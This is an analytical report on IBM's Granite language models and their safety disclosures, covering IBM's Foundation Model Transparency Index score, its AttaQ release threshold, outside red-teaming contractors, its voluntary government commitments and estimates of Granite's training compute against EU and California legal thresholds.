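IBM's most detailed disclosure since its February 2025 post is a report on its Granite models, which it wrote for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led assessment of how much AI developers tell the public. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while the average was 41. IBM's score was the highest in the index's three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

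### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use after release. Two members of the research team scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their answers.

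The team asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven agreed, including IBM. It used public information to compile reports for the other six companies in the index. IBM's flagship model for the assessment was Granite 3.3.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of IBM's lead reflects the work it put into answering. The index measures disclosure, so that work legitimately counts toward the score. IBM was the only company to earn points on six of the indicators.

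On many indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it does not follow the practice the indicator covers. IBM received a point for confirming that it does not work with any government body or AI safety institute to evaluate Granite after release.

IBM missed five points. It did not measure the overlap between its training data and its capability tests, and it did not release a reproducible test of its safeguards. It also gave no usage figures by country, did not name its largest business users and published no statistics on enforcement of its usage policy.

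### IBM's answers on risk and government commitments

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains IBM's answers and the scorers' reasons. IBM earned the point on all five indicators below.

| Indicator | IBM's answer | Scorers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | A model must average 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's set of adversarial questions. A lower score holds the release until safety improves. | IBM discloses risk thresholds. |
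| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | IBM pays Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer to red-team selected models before release. It does not control their results, which they send directly to IBM. | IBM names the evaluators and discloses the terms and payments. |
| External risk evaluation | Robust Intelligence, which Cisco owns, supplies an automated red-teaming tool. HiddenLayer tests Granite's vision model by hand. | IBM names its contractors. |
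| Model theft prevention | IBM restricts access to its training supercomputer and to finished models in storage. After release, anyone can download the weights. | IBM discloses access controls before release and no measures afterwards. |
| Government commitments | IBM lists seven voluntary commitments, including the Seoul commitments. | IBM has signed seven commitments. |

The answers on outside testing fill a gap in the *Responsible Use Guide*, which mentioned an outside tester without naming it. IBM still does not report what either company found. Salesforce and LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which run public model rankings, also had early access, and IBM can choose not to publish their results.

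IBM's list of commitments shows that the company still considered itself a Seoul signatory in 2025. But IBM does not explain how it is carrying out the Seoul commitments or present the AttaQ limit as a response to them. The list also omits the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, although the indicator covers every commitment made to a government body.

In another answer, IBM writes that its AI Ethics Board reviews Granite models, including their proposed features and capabilities, and gives feedback before release. This is more specific than anything in the February post or the guide, but IBM does not describe the Board as approving or blocking releases.

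### A threshold for harmful content

IBM gave no real release threshold in the post or the guide, but the AttaQ limit is one. It has a number and a consequence, as Seoul commitments II and IV require. Outsiders can also check it because IBM has published the questions. Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release a risk evaluation that others could reproduce.

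The limit applies to a model's average score across seven categories: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. Questions about weapons could fall under harmful information or violence, but IBM sets no separate limit for severe risks such as biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

IBM reports category scores for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model, where a higher score is safer. They average 0.85:

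(0.85 + 0.87 + 0.85 + 0.86 + 0.86 + 0.84 + 0.81) ÷ 7 = 0.849

The model therefore passed by about 0.05. IBM does not give category scores for Granite 3.3, the model in the index. Elsewhere in its answers, IBM lists an AttaQ score of 8.15, which is either on a different scale or an error.

Averaging also weakens the limit, because good results in some categories can offset a bad result in another. A model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh would average 0.8 and pass.

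Like IBM's other safety tests, AttaQ does not cover a model that someone has retrained to stop refusing. IBM told the index team that it does not measure risks before safety training, because a base model cannot yet follow instructions and is unsuited to these tests. Wan and colleagues nevertheless count IBM as one of three companies that disclose how well their safeguards work. According to the scorers' notes, IBM earned that point by explaining why it had no such measurement.

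The point for risk thresholds is weak evidence that IBM met its Seoul promise. A company could earn it by disclosing a threshold for any harmful outcome, or by stating that it had no thresholds. Seven of the 13 developers received the point. The indicator's sample answer sets a threshold for biological weapons, so the index team had severe risks in mind, but it did not require companies to address them.

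IBM comes closer to addressing severe risks in its policy on "critical misuse" of Granite, which covers uses that cause material harm in the real world. Its examples include malicious misinformation and foreign-backed cyber operations. IBM's executives decide whether the harm is material, and the Granite team tries to respond within 48 hours or as soon as possible. The policy covers what IBM does after someone has misused a model, but doesn't specify which capabilities would stop IBM from releasing one.

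### The White House commitments

Researchers also examined IBM's record on the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which IBM signed in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. These commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. They do not require companies to set risk thresholds or publish a safety framework.

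*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The team searched for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team resolved disagreements. A zero meant they had not found enough public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise privately and still scored zero.

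IBM scored 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators, matching the average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. IBM came seventh, behind the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI developers.

The White House commitments call for red-teaming on subjects including biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, and a model's control of physical or other systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed they had covered all the listed risks. IBM also scored 0% on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies. IBM has since described its access controls in its report to the transparency index.

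The study does not assess IBM's response to Seoul, because its evidence ends five weeks before the February post. The White House commitments also define their scope differently. For IBM and the other companies that joined in September 2023, they cover models more powerful than the company's most advanced one. A company therefore could not exclude its next, more powerful model just because other developers had better ones.

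### Later Granite releases

IBM has continued to expand the Granite family. The largest Granite 4.0 model has 32 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active at a time, and IBM designed the family partly for AI agents. Granite 4.1 followed in 2026, with models of up to 30 billion parameters (van Weelie, 2026, *IBM Releases Granite 4.1*).

With Granite 4.2, IBM turned to machine unlearning, which aims to remove unwanted behaviour from a model without fully retraining it. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* says the company is working with the firm Hirundo to reduce "undesirable model outputs". Developers could in principle use unlearning to remove hazardous biological knowledge, but IBM does not mention that use in describing its work with Hirundo.

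In late 2026, IBM's main public page on the subject was *Granite trust, safety and security*. IBM writes there that it aligns its language models with a safety policy and a risk taxonomy and red-teams them with its own open-source software. It also signs the models cryptographically so that users can check that they came from IBM. Granite's management system is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

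These add to the safeguards in the February post, but the page names no framework or threshold for severe risks. The page would be an obvious place to link to such a framework, so the lack of a link suggests that IBM had still not published one, though one could exist elsewhere. It is also unclear whether IBM has revised the February post.

### The EU code of practice

On 1 August 2025, IBM was also among the first 26 signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

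*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Companies that follow this chapter must write a safety framework covering severe risks.

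IBM's signature therefore does not show that it has agreed to write a safety framework. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a provider without a systemic-risk model may choose to follow the safety chapter, but must then specify which models it will cover. The Commission lists IBM as a signatory but does not state whether IBM made that choice.

### Granite's training compute and the law

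Whether the law requires a framework from IBM depends largely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks if they have a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million. IBM's revenue is well above that threshold, so the California requirement depends on compute.

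IBM disclosed the compute for Granite 3.0 8B in its report to the index. It multiplied the operations its processors performed per hour by the total number of processor-hours:

6.8 × 10¹⁷ × 832,102 = 5.66 × 10²³ operations

The EU threshold is about 18 times higher, and California's about 177 times. IBM also estimated the compute for the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, at 5.30 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if regulators attributed all of it to one model, it would be about half the EU threshold.

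These figures are for an older generation, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate for newer models: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six. For Granite 3.0 8B, which IBM trained on 12 trillion tokens, this gives 5.8 × 10²³, close to IBM's own figure. Van Weelie reports about 15 trillion tokens for Granite 4.1, so the estimate for its largest model is:

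6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

| Model or family | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite 3.0 8B, final training run | 5.66 × 10²³ | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Granite 4.1 30B, estimate | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 27% | 2.7% |
| Whole Granite 3.0 family, with experiments | 5.30 × 10²⁴ | 53% | 5.3% |

Based on these figures, neither law requires IBM to publish a severe-risk framework for these models. This is less certain under EU law than under California law, because the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

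A larger model could change IBM's position in Europe. Granite 4.1 30B's estimated training compute is almost five times that of Granite 3.0 8B, and another increase of about four times would exceed the EU threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that threshold at roughly 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion.
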